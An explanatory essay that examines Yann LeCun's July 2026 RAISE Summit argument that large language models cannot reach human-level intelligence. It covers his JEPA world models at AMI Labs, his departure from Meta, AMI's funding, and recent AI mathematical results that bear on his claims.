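# Yann LeCun's case against large language models and for AMI's world models, as made at the RAISE Summit in July 2026

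## What LeCun said at the RAISE Summit, and the terms needed to follow it

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with two other researchers for their work on neural networks. He believes that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will not lead to machines as intelligent as people, no matter how large the models are. In late 2025 he left Meta after twelve years and co-founded AMI Labs in Paris to build what he calls world models, which are systems that learn, largely from video and other sensor data, to predict the results of their actions. He explained both decisions on 9 July 2026 at the RAISE Summit, an AI industry conference in Paris.

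LeCun's reputation rests on the convolutional neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets through repeated small corrections. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image, so it can recognise a shape wherever it appears. LeCun developed it at Bell Laboratories from the late 1980s, at first to read handwriting, and later versions now run in phone cameras, medical scanners and driver-assistance systems. He shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for the wider body of work that made neural networks practical.

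LeCun held two posts at Meta, which press coverage tends to treat as one. The speaker biography from ECCV (2026), a computer vision conference where he gave a keynote in September, lists him as founding director of Facebook AI Research, the company's research laboratory, from 2013 to 2017 and as chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025. The distinction has some bearing on his later quarrel with the company. In a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun said that nobody reported to him and that he ran no organisation, which suggests that he was not in charge of the models as chief scientist.

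The RAISE Summit brought about 9,000 people to the Carrousel du Louvre on 8 and 9 July. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand write in *La Machine #85* that the crowd had stopped asking whether AI works and wanted to know who could build enough power plants, chips and data centres to keep up with demand. LeCun spent his half-hour with Tom Mackenzie of Bloomberg on a question most of that audience had put aside: whether the technology behind that demand can reach human-level intelligence.

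Two press reports cover most of what he said. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) contains nearly all the direct quotations. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* covers the same claims in the same order, with more explanation but almost entirely in paraphrase. The organisers of the RAISE Summit have also put the 2026 sessions on YouTube. Some of the most quotable phrases come from the reporters. "Hit a wall" is a headline writer's phrase, and as far as the two reports show, LeCun did not use the word "detour" to describe the LLM era. Neither report quotes him calling LLMs a "dead end", the phrase most often used to sum up his position. In the 2025 interview, he had complained that people repeat it without his qualification that he means a dead end on the way to human-level AI.

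LeCun had made much the same case before July, in a lecture at Brown University on 1 April and, as Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) recounts, at the VivaTech conference in Paris on 17 June. He made it again at the university Sciences Po on 16 September, where, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he told the audience that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. The longer versions are useful because the argument depends heavily on a few definitions that a stage interview leaves out.

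### The vocabulary

An LLM reads and writes *tokens*. A token is one item from a fixed list of word pieces and other symbols. A common word is usually a single token, but a rarer one such as "dishwasher" may be split into "dish" and "washer". LeCun often says that a token is more or less a word, which is accurate enough for most purposes. *World Models* (2026), the slides of his Brown lecture, puts the training text of a typical LLM at about 30 trillion tokens, or 20 trillion words, which is three tokens for every two words.

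Most of an LLM's training consists of *next-token prediction*. The network receives a stretch of text, say "She filled the kettle to make some", and assigns a probability to every token on the list: perhaps 0.6 to "tea", 0.3 to "coffee" and 0.0001 to "gravel". The training procedure compares this with the token that really came next and adjusts the parameters so that the real one would have received a higher probability. In symbols, training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

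$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the network computed for it from the tokens before it. If the next word was "tea", the penalty at that position is $-\log 0.6$, about 0.5. If it was "gravel", the penalty is about 9.2. To generate text, the network picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

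Companies then usually train the model further to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. LeCun describes part of this second stage in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation with the technologist James Manyika. People rate the model's answers, or a computer checks them if they are programs or mathematical proofs, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. So "a machine that predicts the next word" describes an LLM after the first stage of training better than it describes the finished product.

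Next-token prediction doesn't need anyone to label the data, because the text itself contains the answers. This is called *self-supervised learning*. A reader can do it with a newspaper by covering a word, guessing it, and then checking. The older method, supervised learning, needs a person to write "cat" under each picture of a cat. LeCun had campaigned for self-supervised learning for years, and he told Manyika that he had not expected its great success to come in language. He had spent a decade trying to make it work on video, hoping that a network able to predict what happens next in a film would have to learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently of one another. Video turned out to be much harder than text. LLMs succeeded by applying a training principle he promoted to a kind of data that did not particularly interest him, and his complaint concerns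 what the network has to predict.

A *representation* is the list of numbers into which a network turns an input, and the *representation space* is the set of all such lists it could produce. When LeCun calls a representation "abstract", he means that it leaves out detail in the way a metro map does. The map omits the streets, the distances and most of the bends in the track, but keeps the order of the stations and the places where lines meet, which is what a passenger needs to predict where a train will go. LeCun's favourite example is the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which relates the pressure $P$ and volume $V$ of a gas to its amount $n$ and temperature $T$ (with $R$ a constant). It predicts the pressure very well while ignoring the position and speed of every molecule, which nobody could measure. He also thinks that the choice of representation can make a hard prediction easy. Seen from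 the Earth, some planets appear to reverse direction, and astronomers who put the Earth at the centre needed complicated rules to predict when. In a model with the Sun at the centre, the reversals follow from the Earth overtaking its neighbours.

That leaves the *world model*. In the lecture report, Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun defines it as a system that takes the current state of the world and an action one imagines taking, and predicts the state that would result:

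$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

with $s_t$ the state now, $a_t$ the action and $s_{t+1}$ the state afterwards. Someone who wants the jar at the back of a crowded shelf uses a model of this sort. Pulling it straight out would knock over the one in front, so the front jar comes out first. The example also contains *planning*, which is the use LeCun has in mind: run several candidate actions through the model and choose the sequence with the best predicted result.

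LeCun's use of *world model* is narrower than the equation. He wants a predictor that works in an abstract representation space, and among the things he says a world model should not be are a world simulator, a digital twin and a video generation system. Someone who calls a video generator a world model may mean something he would reject. He objects to *generative models*, his term for models that produce the data themselves, such as words or pixels. His alternative is the *joint embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, a network that predicts the representation of a missing or future input rather than the input itself.

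### The claims, in order

The first five claims below form a single argument: two observations about what machines cannot do, an explanation of why, a proposed solution, and a reason to think there will be enough data to train it. The last three concern companies and countries. A listener could accept either group without the other. For example, a shared open model might be worth building even if LeCun is wrong about LLMs.

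1. **LLMs fail on signals from the real world.** They can pass the bar exam and write code, LeCun said, but with video or the output of industrial sensors they are "completely useless, essentially". The Next Web paraphrases his reason, which is that a language model knows the world only through text, or through images that engineers have turned into tokens and mixed with text.

2. **Machines lag behind a child, and even behind a cat.** There is no Level 5 car, meaning one that drives itself anywhere with no human ready to take over, and there is no domestic robot. Of this passage French Tech Journal quotes only the words "or even what a cat can do". The April slides show what sort of child he has in mind: a ten-year-old who clears the dinner table and fills the dishwasher without having to learn how, and a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours.

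3. **Predicting pixels does not work.** If a camera pans across a room, no system can know exactly what will come into view, and one that has to predict every pixel ends up with a blurry average. LeCun concluded, as French Tech Journal quotes him, that "the very idea of a generative model" fails in the real world. Taken alone that sounds plainly false, since video generators exist and sell. He had been more careful in the 2025 interview that Digital Watch transcribed, where he granted to Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic that a system can learn to make attractive video and denied that this amounts to understanding the physics underneath.

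4. **Predicting in an abstract space does.** Drop a bottle, and anyone can tell that it will fall and perhaps splash, though nobody can say where each droplet will land. A JEPA should keep the fall and discard the droplets. LeCun said that V-JEPA, the version for video, can already flag physically impossible events. Both reports credit these models to AMI, which is a little generous: V-JEPA 2 came out in 2025 with a page on Meta's website, before the company existed, and LeCun credits the V-JEPA work to people who are now on AMI's team.

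5. **A small child has taken in as much data as an LLM.** The public text on the internet comes to roughly $10^{14}$ bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read, and about the same amount reaches a child through the eyes in four years. The quoted sentence is "A four-year-old has seen as much training data as the biggest LLMs." In the line under its headline, The Next Web turned this into the claim that a child *learns more about the world* by watching than the biggest chatbot does from text. LeCun may well believe that too, but it is a different and much stronger statement than one about the number of bytes.

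6. **Meta was the wrong home for this work.** Both reports give his account in paraphrase. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, supported the research, but during 2025 the company threw itself into catching up on LLMs, and the likely early customers for world models are factories and power plants, which Meta does not serve. AMI had by then raised $1.03 billion, as Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported in March.

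7. **Countries should train an open model together.** LeCun presented Project Tapestry, a plan for a shared foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can adapt). Each participant would train it on its own data and its own machines and pass on only the resulting parameters. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) page names him as chief science advisor. The quoted words here are about the stakes. The West, he said, has "no credible provider of open AI platforms" left, and if a few American or Chinese assistants come to carry all information, "this is the end of local culture".

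8. **Europe still has an opening.** Silicon Valley is stuck in "a trench that everybody is digging", because any company that climbs out of the LLM race fears falling behind in it. World models are a different race, and of that one LeCun said: "Europe has not lost that race."

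## Why LeCun left Meta and what AMI is meant to do

The two reports of the RAISE talk weigh LeCun's reasons for leaving Meta differently. French Tech Journal calls the poor fit between industrial customers and a company that runs social networks the bigger issue, while The Next Web puts Meta's turn towards LLMs first and treats the poor fit as an additional practical matter. He does not claim in either report that anyone blocked his work, and he said that Zuckerberg and Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, had backed it.

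He had told the story at greater length three weeks earlier at VivaTech, in a conversation with the journalist Steven Levy that is available on Dailymotion with a transcript. Meta at the time had two separate AI groups: FAIR, which did fundamental research, and a product group with very short-term goals, which built Meta's Llama language models. Starting in late 2024, LeCun suggested to Zuckerberg that Meta put a third organisation between them, so that FAIR would be free to pursue ambitious long-term projects. Zuckerberg created one in 2025, called TBD Lab, but FAIR then had to contribute to its work, which gave the researchers the short-term goals LeCun had hoped to spare them. He also disliked talk of restricting what researchers could publish. He said his own project kept its support, though "the general ambience was not as favourable", and added that he was neither angry nor bitter.

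Other accounts are less friendly. Fortune (2025) reported in November that several former employees had described FAIR as "dying a slow death" while Meta favoured its commercial teams. It also reported that more than half of the original Llama paper's authors had left within months of its publication, and that Meta had cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October. This suggests the decline began well before the turn LeCun dates to 2025. According to Global Finance's *Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta*, LeCun knew it was time to go when Zuckerberg put Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge of AI strategy. Neither report of the RAISE talk mentions Wang.

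These versions can all be true, since Wang's arrival was part of the same turn towards LLMs, but they leave different impressions of whether LeCun left to pursue his own strategy or because Meta passed him over. If the talks with Zuckerberg began in late 2024, the disagreement is older than Wang's appointment, which favours LeCun's version, but that date comes from LeCun himself. There is also evidence of friction before he left. Tech Brew (2025) quotes him telling an MIT audience that he had "been not making friends in various corners of Silicon Valley, including at Meta" by predicting that world models would replace today's LLMs within three to five years.

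### His part in Llama

LeCun says he had no technical influence on Llama, which is his answer to critics who might link his departure to his own language models falling behind. He made the claim in an interview with Jacob Effron for the *Unsupervised Learning* podcast, which French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* summarises. It fits his earlier statement that he ran no organisation at Meta.

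LeCun did have a say in whether to make Llama open. Before the release of Llama 2 in 2023, Zuckerberg and about 40 senior people debated the question every week. LeCun argued "vehemently" for openness, as did Bosworth, and Zuckerberg eventually agreed. LeCun thinks many start-ups exist because of that decision.

LeCun worked in a different department from the one that built Meta's large language models, so the failures of later Llama models are poor evidence against his judgement. For the same reason, his years at Meta lend limited support to his case, and his argument that such models can't reach human-level intelligence has to be judged on its technical merits.

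### How good was the fit?

The point about customers is only partly convincing. Meta does not sell control systems to power plants, but it does sell smart glasses, and AMI's launch statement, reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), includes wearable devices among the intended uses. LeCun told Wired that AMI's models might one day run the assistant in those glasses, according to Abdullahi's *Yann LeCun, Meta's Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup*. Axios' *AI's next act* (2025) also reported that Meta was developing its own world models for robotics and to make its video models more realistic.

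Abdullahi quotes LeCun as saying that he told Zuckerberg, "I can do this faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta," and that Zuckerberg replied that the two could work together. Meta did not invest. In December 2025, Smith (2025) wrote in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* that the companies planned a partnership. heise online's *World model instead of LLM* reported that they were still discussing one in March 2026. Speed was probably the most important of the three advantages LeCun claimed, because a company can slow down a project it supports by moving the surrounding researchers to other work.

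### A jet engine as an example

LeCun hopes to have applications for aircraft engines, cars and robots within three to five years, according to Global Finance. At RAISE he also mentioned power plants and drug manufacturing.

A turbofan, the type of engine that hangs under an airliner's wing, has sensors for temperature, pressure, shaft speed, vibration and fuel flow. A heavily instrumented one can have more than a thousand sensors. A computer on the engine already reads the important ones many times a second and adjusts the fuel to give the thrust the pilot wants without overheating anything. On the ground, engineers track how the readings drift from one flight to the next. Suppose the limit for the gas leaving the turbine at take-off is 950 °C, this engine now peaks at 920 °C, and wear and dirt add 1 °C every ten flights. Extending a straight line through the past readings shows that the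 engine would reach the limit in 300 flights. If washing the compressor lowers the peak by 8 °C, a wash today would add another 80 flights.

Now the airline considers moving the aircraft to a desert route. The straight line is no help, because it works only if future flights resemble past ones. A world model would take in recent readings from all the sensors and the proposed action, "wash the engine, then fly the desert route". It would reduce the readings to a representation of the engine's condition, leaving out the unpredictable flicker in each sensor, and then predict how that condition changes. If it had learned from a large fleet that sand doubles the rate of wear, it would predict a rise of 1 °C every five flights, leaving 190 flights after the wash instead of the 380 if the aircraft stays on its current route. The planner can then book an earlier overhaul or send a different aircraft.

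Engineers also have tools for this kind of question. Engine makers use models built from the equations for gas flow and heat. Refineries and chemical plants have for decades used model predictive control, in which a computer predicts what several sequences of valve settings would do over the next few hours, picks the best sequence, carries out its first step, then measures again and repeats. This is very close to what LeCun means by planning with a world model. The main difference is that engineers choose the variables and fit the equations for each plant, whereas AMI wants a network to learn from raw sensor data which patterns matter.

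How useful a learned model is depends on how well people already understand the machine. The physics of a jet engine is fairly well known, so a learned model would have to compete with strong physics-based models. Drug manufacturing looks more promising, at least where it relies on living cells grown in tanks, because nobody can write equations for everything a cell does. In both cases, the records contain few failures, because operators work hard to prevent them, and mostly show the actions that existing procedures recommend. A network trained on these records has little basis for predicting the effects of an untried action, which is when a prediction would be most useful.

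In March 2026, Sacra, an investment research site, described AMI as still doing fundamental research. It said AMI planned to continue training on video before testing applications with industrial partners.

### People, money and timetable

LeCun is AMI's executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun is its chief executive. LeBrun used to head engineering at FAIR and later co-founded Nabla, a French company whose software turns doctors' conversations with patients into medical notes. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* lists Saining Xie as chief science officer, Michael Rabbat as head of world models, and Laurent Solly, formerly Meta's vice-president for Europe, as chief operating officer. AMI is headquartered in Paris and has offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore. It has none on the American west coast or in China, which LeCun said at RAISE was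 "by design for now".

AMI had only about a dozen employees in March, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*. Its founders had set out in December to raise €500 million and ended up raising $1.03 billion, or about €884 million. Bloomberg reported that the investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before adding their own money, so they received a little under a quarter of it. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that AMI had reached this valuation without a product or a research result.

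By LeCun's count, about 40% of AMI's investors are European, 33% American and 27% Asian. They include Samsung, Toyota's venture fund, the shipping company CMA CGM and the Dassault group, which all own factories, ships or aircraft or belong to groups that do. French Tech Journal mentioned "zero Silicon Valley VC money" in its summary of the podcast. That is true of venture capital firms, but the chip maker Nvidia, which has its headquarters in Silicon Valley, is also an investor.

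The first partner is Nabla, which will get early access to AMI's models and hopes to use them in healthcare systems that the FDA would certify. It is an odd choice for a company whose founder talks about turbines and power plants, since Nabla's existing product works with speech and text, where LLMs are strongest. Nabla is also LeBrun's own company, and Smith reported that LeBrun would remain its chairman and chief AI scientist. Nabla may turn out to be a useful place to test the technology, but its partnership is little evidence that an unconnected customer would want it.

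AMI did not promise quick revenue. LeBrun said in March that it was not the kind of start-up that "can release a product in three months". LeCun sounded more impatient, telling Wired that the first models would come "quickly" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By December 2026 AMI had announced no product, but its people had been publishing research. French Tech Journal's *AMI Labs Builds Its Next Research Bench Through Internships* reports that an intern, Ying Wang, is the lead author of a paper on planning accepted for 2026 by ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. On 29 October LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study on small models and LLMs. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) says the study reports that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size.

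LeCun's longer-range predictions are somewhat hard to reconcile. On the podcast he predicted that the industry would recognise the shift away from LLMs by early 2027. In his autumn 2025 talk at MIT, he predicted that world models would be the dominant kind of AI within three to five years, so between 2028 and 2030. He hopes to have the first applications for engines and cars at about the same time. Fortune also reported his earlier estimate that such systems might take about a decade to mature. These predictions refer to different events and do not strictly contradict one another, but it would be unusual for a technology to dominate its field at about the time its first industrial applications appear.

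### His stake in the argument

In an October interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun said that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with the dangers of AI. It is fair to ask whether he has an agenda too, because he chairs a company that has no product and whose value rests largely on investors believing that LLMs will fall short and world models will not.

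LeCun was saying in public that larger LLMs would not reach human-level intelligence while he worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on them. Agreeing with his employer would have been more comfortable, so his financial interest in AMI can't explain where his opinion came from. It is more likely to affect how certain he sounds, how soon he expects results, and how generously he describes what AMI's models can already do, and those are the parts of the talk to discount. The people who run LLM companies have a far larger financial interest in their own claims, as LeCun often points out. Brown University reported that in his April lecture he said "hundreds of billions" depended on LLMs reaching human level, an idea he called "complete BS".

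Investors may have put money into AMI as insurance, without thinking LeCun is probably right, although the university's report took the fundraising as a sign that they were coming round to his view. A billion dollars is less than 1% of "hundreds of billions". Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains large models and would do well whether or not he is right.

### The trench and the European opening

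LeCun thinks incentives lead so many clever people to pursue the same approach. He said at VivaTech that the companies hire one another's engineers and work on the same thing, so none of them can risk deviating. A laboratory that moved a third of its researchers to a project with a five-year horizon would have a noticeably worse chatbot for its customers by next spring. He calls the result a monoculture and the people in it "LLM-pilled". Smith reported that LeCun had put it more strongly at a Paris conference in December 2025, saying that Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized" and that anyone who wanted to do this kind of research had to leave.

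LeCun's experience at Meta gives some support to his claim that Silicon Valley is unable to do this work. The chief executive backed Meta's world-model project, but the company still moved researchers to LLMs when it fell behind on them. However, Meta is itself a Silicon Valley company and had funded his work for years before that, which counts against his claim.

Other companies besides AMI are working on world models. Google and Nvidia have built them, according to Tech Brew, and Axios reported that OpenAI saw better video models as a possible route to one. World Labs, the San Francisco company of the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raised about a billion dollars shortly before AMI did. By June, American venture capitalists were funding start-ups that build world models for video games and weather prediction, according to Fortune (2026). In March, LeBrun had predicted that within six months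 every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money.

LeCun can reply that much of this work generates video or 3D scenes, which he does not count as a world model. If he is right, the claim narrows to saying that American companies are exploring several alternatives to LLMs, but few have bet on predicting in an abstract space, as AMI's JEPA does. This is easier to defend than "a trench that everybody is digging", although that phrase probably does describe where most of the money goes. But Google can afford to fund both LLMs and world models, and a company that can do this does not have to fall behind in one to try the other.

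Continued results also give companies a better reason than fear to keep developing large language models. In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* discussed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, by the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude. LeCun regards mathematics as a special case, because there manipulating symbols is itself the reasoning. But a manager could still reasonably want more results like that proof.

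Europe's opportunity depends on how long the larger companies stay focused on large language models, and LeCun expects that to change soon. If the industry recognises by early 2027 that world models are the better approach, Google and Meta could move researchers and computers to them while AMI is still some years from the applications it hopes to sell. Europe's lead would then consist mostly of people and their know-how, which could move elsewhere. LeCun presents AMI as a global company rather than a national champion, with a third of its investors in the United States, so its success would be only partly European.

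American companies are also making acquisitions in Paris. Runway, an American video-generation company that now describes its products as world models, announced on 8 September that it had acquired Kinetix, a Paris research laboratory working on robotics. Three weeks later it presented a robot-control model that it had first trained on video. Both accounts come from a sponsored essay in *Runway* that the company's co-chief executive, Germanidis, helped to write, so they deserve the same caution as any company's account of itself. American AI companies have been interested in Paris for years. Meta opened a FAIR laboratory there in 2015, after LeCun persuaded it to.

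## What it means to call language models a dead end

People who call LLMs a dead end may mean any of four things:

1. LLMs are useless for anything except sequences of symbols, so they have little to offer with video or the readings from a machine.
2. Making LLMs bigger will never produce human-level intelligence.
3. Something else will have largely replaced LLMs within about five years.
4. LLMs will have no part in the system that eventually reaches human level.

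None of these claims follows from the others. A propeller aircraft will never reach the Moon, however big its engine, because a propeller needs air to push against, but airlines still fly propeller aircraft every day.

### What LeCun has committed himself to

When LeCun calls LLMs a dead end, he usually names the goal he thinks they won't reach. Storyboard18's *Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about AI is wrong* (2026) reported in January that he considers them a dead end on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Later that month, Cade Metz wrote in the New York Times that LeCun thinks LLMs "can get only so powerful", in a passage reproduced in New Savanna's *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026).

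LeCun's claim about scaling has become broader. In May 2025 he told the interviewer Alex Kantrowitz that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* The word "just" meant that a company might still succeed if it also changed how it trained its larger models. By December he had rejected that possibility too. On The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), he said "It's just never going to work" of the whole programme, including the usual additions of synthetic data, thousands of people hired to teach the model, and new forms of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

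LeCun sounded milder at VivaTech in June. Observer reported him as saying that building better language models could be one path, though "it's kind of a slow way". Taken literally, this contradicts what he had said in December, since a slow path still leads to the goal. But the concession is in Observer's paraphrase, and in the same conversation he said that getting past the limits of current systems would require new paradigms. It was probably a loose remark. By September, at Sciences Po, he was again saying that LLMs were not a viable path.

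LeCun also stands by the claim that LLMs are useless with real-world signals, but he exempts coding as well as mathematics, for the same reason. He told Gamble this in *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor in AMI, and readily agreed that today's models are useful and have a market.

His position on replacement is less clear. TechCrunch reported that at Davos in January 2025 he gave the current kind of LLM a shelf life of three to five years, after which no sensible person would make one the central component of an AI system. At MIT that autumn, he predicted that world models would dominate within three to five years. But he told his audience at Brown University that "at the very best" people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human intelligence. If world models are only on a good path by 2031, they are unlikely to have replaced LLMs in programming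 and office work by then. To be consistent, he can claim at most that LLMs will lose their central place.

LeCun still sees a role for LLMs in the final system. He told Gamble that language would "serve as an interface to a system that thinks". His own research group has already built something similar by connecting its video model, V-JEPA 2, to an LLM so that it could answer questions about videos, according to the abstract reproduced by Language Log. In his April slides, LeCun does tell scientists interested in human-level AI, in capital letters, not to work on LLMs. That advice is about where new ideas are needed, and a researcher could follow it and still use somebody else's LLM as the language interface.

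### Intelligence as speed of learning

LeCun's confidence rests on how he defines intelligence. In the same slides, he describes it as the ability to "accomplish new tasks and solve new problems" with little or no training. By that definition, having many skills or knowing many facts is not enough.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, turn this into a proposal for the whole field in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They want researchers to stop aiming for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, because they think the term wrongly treats human intelligence as general. People are good at what their ancestors needed to survive and bad at most other things. Magnus Carlsen is probably the best human chess player ever, but a programmer can fairly easily write software that beats him. They propose aiming instead for a system that can learn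 to outdo people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns a new skill.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider a brain general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that nobody has enough of any of these, and that people can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems with what they have. The two sides mean different things by "general", and whose meaning prevails matters little. The proposed measure matters more because it changes who is ahead.

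The reactions to Levent Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 show the difference. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, judges intelligence by the hardest thing a system has achieved. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports that he called such a proof the pinnacle of intellectual accomplishment and concluded that superintelligence is arriving. Musk said much the same. LeCun answered Musk on 22 November by pointing to teenagers who learn to drive in 20 hours and eight-year-olds who can do what no robot can. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes him as saying, "That's a rather strange kind of superintelligence." He did not dispute the proof, but by his measure a system can prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be slow-witted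 if it needs enormous amounts of practice to learn something new.

One person who replied to him pointed out that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training. The objection has merit, because if the years a child spends handling cups and plates don't count as training for loading a dishwasher, then an LLM's first stage of training shouldn't count against it when it later meets an unfamiliar puzzle. LeCun could reply that the child has never loaded a dishwasher, whereas AI companies train their models on thousands of tasks resembling the ones in the test. The disagreement would then be about how new the test is to the model.

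Goldfeder and colleagues write that their definition is closest to François Chollet's, which measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize, whose test ARC-AGI-3 was built with this in mind. It puts players in small game-like worlds without instructions, so they have to work out both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all its environments, and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

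LeCun could reasonably object that these worlds are small grids of coloured squares, which suit a machine that reads symbols, and that the companies had eight months to prepare for this type of game. But in his April slides he also asks why AI systems can't solve new problems the first time they see them, and he did not limit that question to kitchen tasks. Systems built on LLMs went from almost no marks to full or nearly full marks within a year on the test that comes closest to his own definition.

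### When a system stops being an LLM

The leading systems of 2026 still produce tokens, but they do much more than continue a text. Their makers have trained them extensively by reinforcement learning. They write out long chains of reasoning before answering, run programs, look things up and accept images. Some produce many candidate answers and select one. How much of the recent evidence bears on LeCun's claim depends on whether these systems are still LLMs in his sense.

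In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun said that a "pure LLM" does no search, meaning that it doesn't generate possible solutions, check them and keep the best. If an LLM proposes many sequences of tokens and a second network picks the best one, he said, the system is no longer a pure LLM, although he considers this a very primitive kind of search. He would prefer a system to search among abstract representations, as he thinks people do, before it puts anything into words. He told Gamble that chain of thought, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps, is a "very, very inefficient way" of forcing a token predictor to approach reasoning.

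If the 2026 systems are not LLMs, their successes don't count against LeCun's claim that LLMs are a dead end. The claim may even be correct, since the companies did have to add things to next-token prediction. But it would have little bearing on the industry, because no leading company is betting on a pure LLM. His complaint that everyone in Silicon Valley is digging the same trench would then be about an approach those companies no longer take.

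If language models with reinforcement learning, post-training or search added still count as LLMs, LeCun's claim is bold, and each new success of these systems is evidence against it. This reading fits his statements better. His December list of things that would never work included reinforcement learning and post-training, so he evidently meant to cover the improved systems too. He rejects any system built around a token predictor, whatever else its makers add, so he can't treat a successful search as proof that the system is no longer an LLM.

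### Mathematics, code and research

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs the next day and found every step valid.

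Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". He singled out Claude's suggestion that, for a sum over the first $X$ whole numbers, a certain chain of mathematical transformations should have $\sqrt{X}$ links, so a sum over the first million numbers would need a thousand. In his letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he expects this line alone to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he also admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

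The proof was one of several such successes. In May an OpenAI model had settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This problem compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ below, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. The two look almost the same, but the determinant can be calculated quickly for larger tables, while the new proofs show that additions and multiplications alone give no comparably fast way to calculate the permanent.

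LeCun answers that mathematics is a special case. He deserves some credit for saying so before the autumn, in an interview with Gamble that had appeared by June, so he did not invent the exception to explain away the Riemann proof. But the exception now covers a great deal. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun had argued that developers must train an LLM for every situation it may encounter, and that it produces nonsense when a question falls outside its training. Nobody could have trained Claude on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed.

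The proof is also hard to reconcile with the case for specialised systems. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method does better than the others when averaged over every possible problem. They conclude that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. The theorem is sound, but it does not rule out one system that is good at most of the problems people care about, which are a small and orderly fraction of all possible problems. According to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Alpöge used an unreleased version of the Claude chatbot. A model from the same family also translated about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising, according to the programmer Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026).

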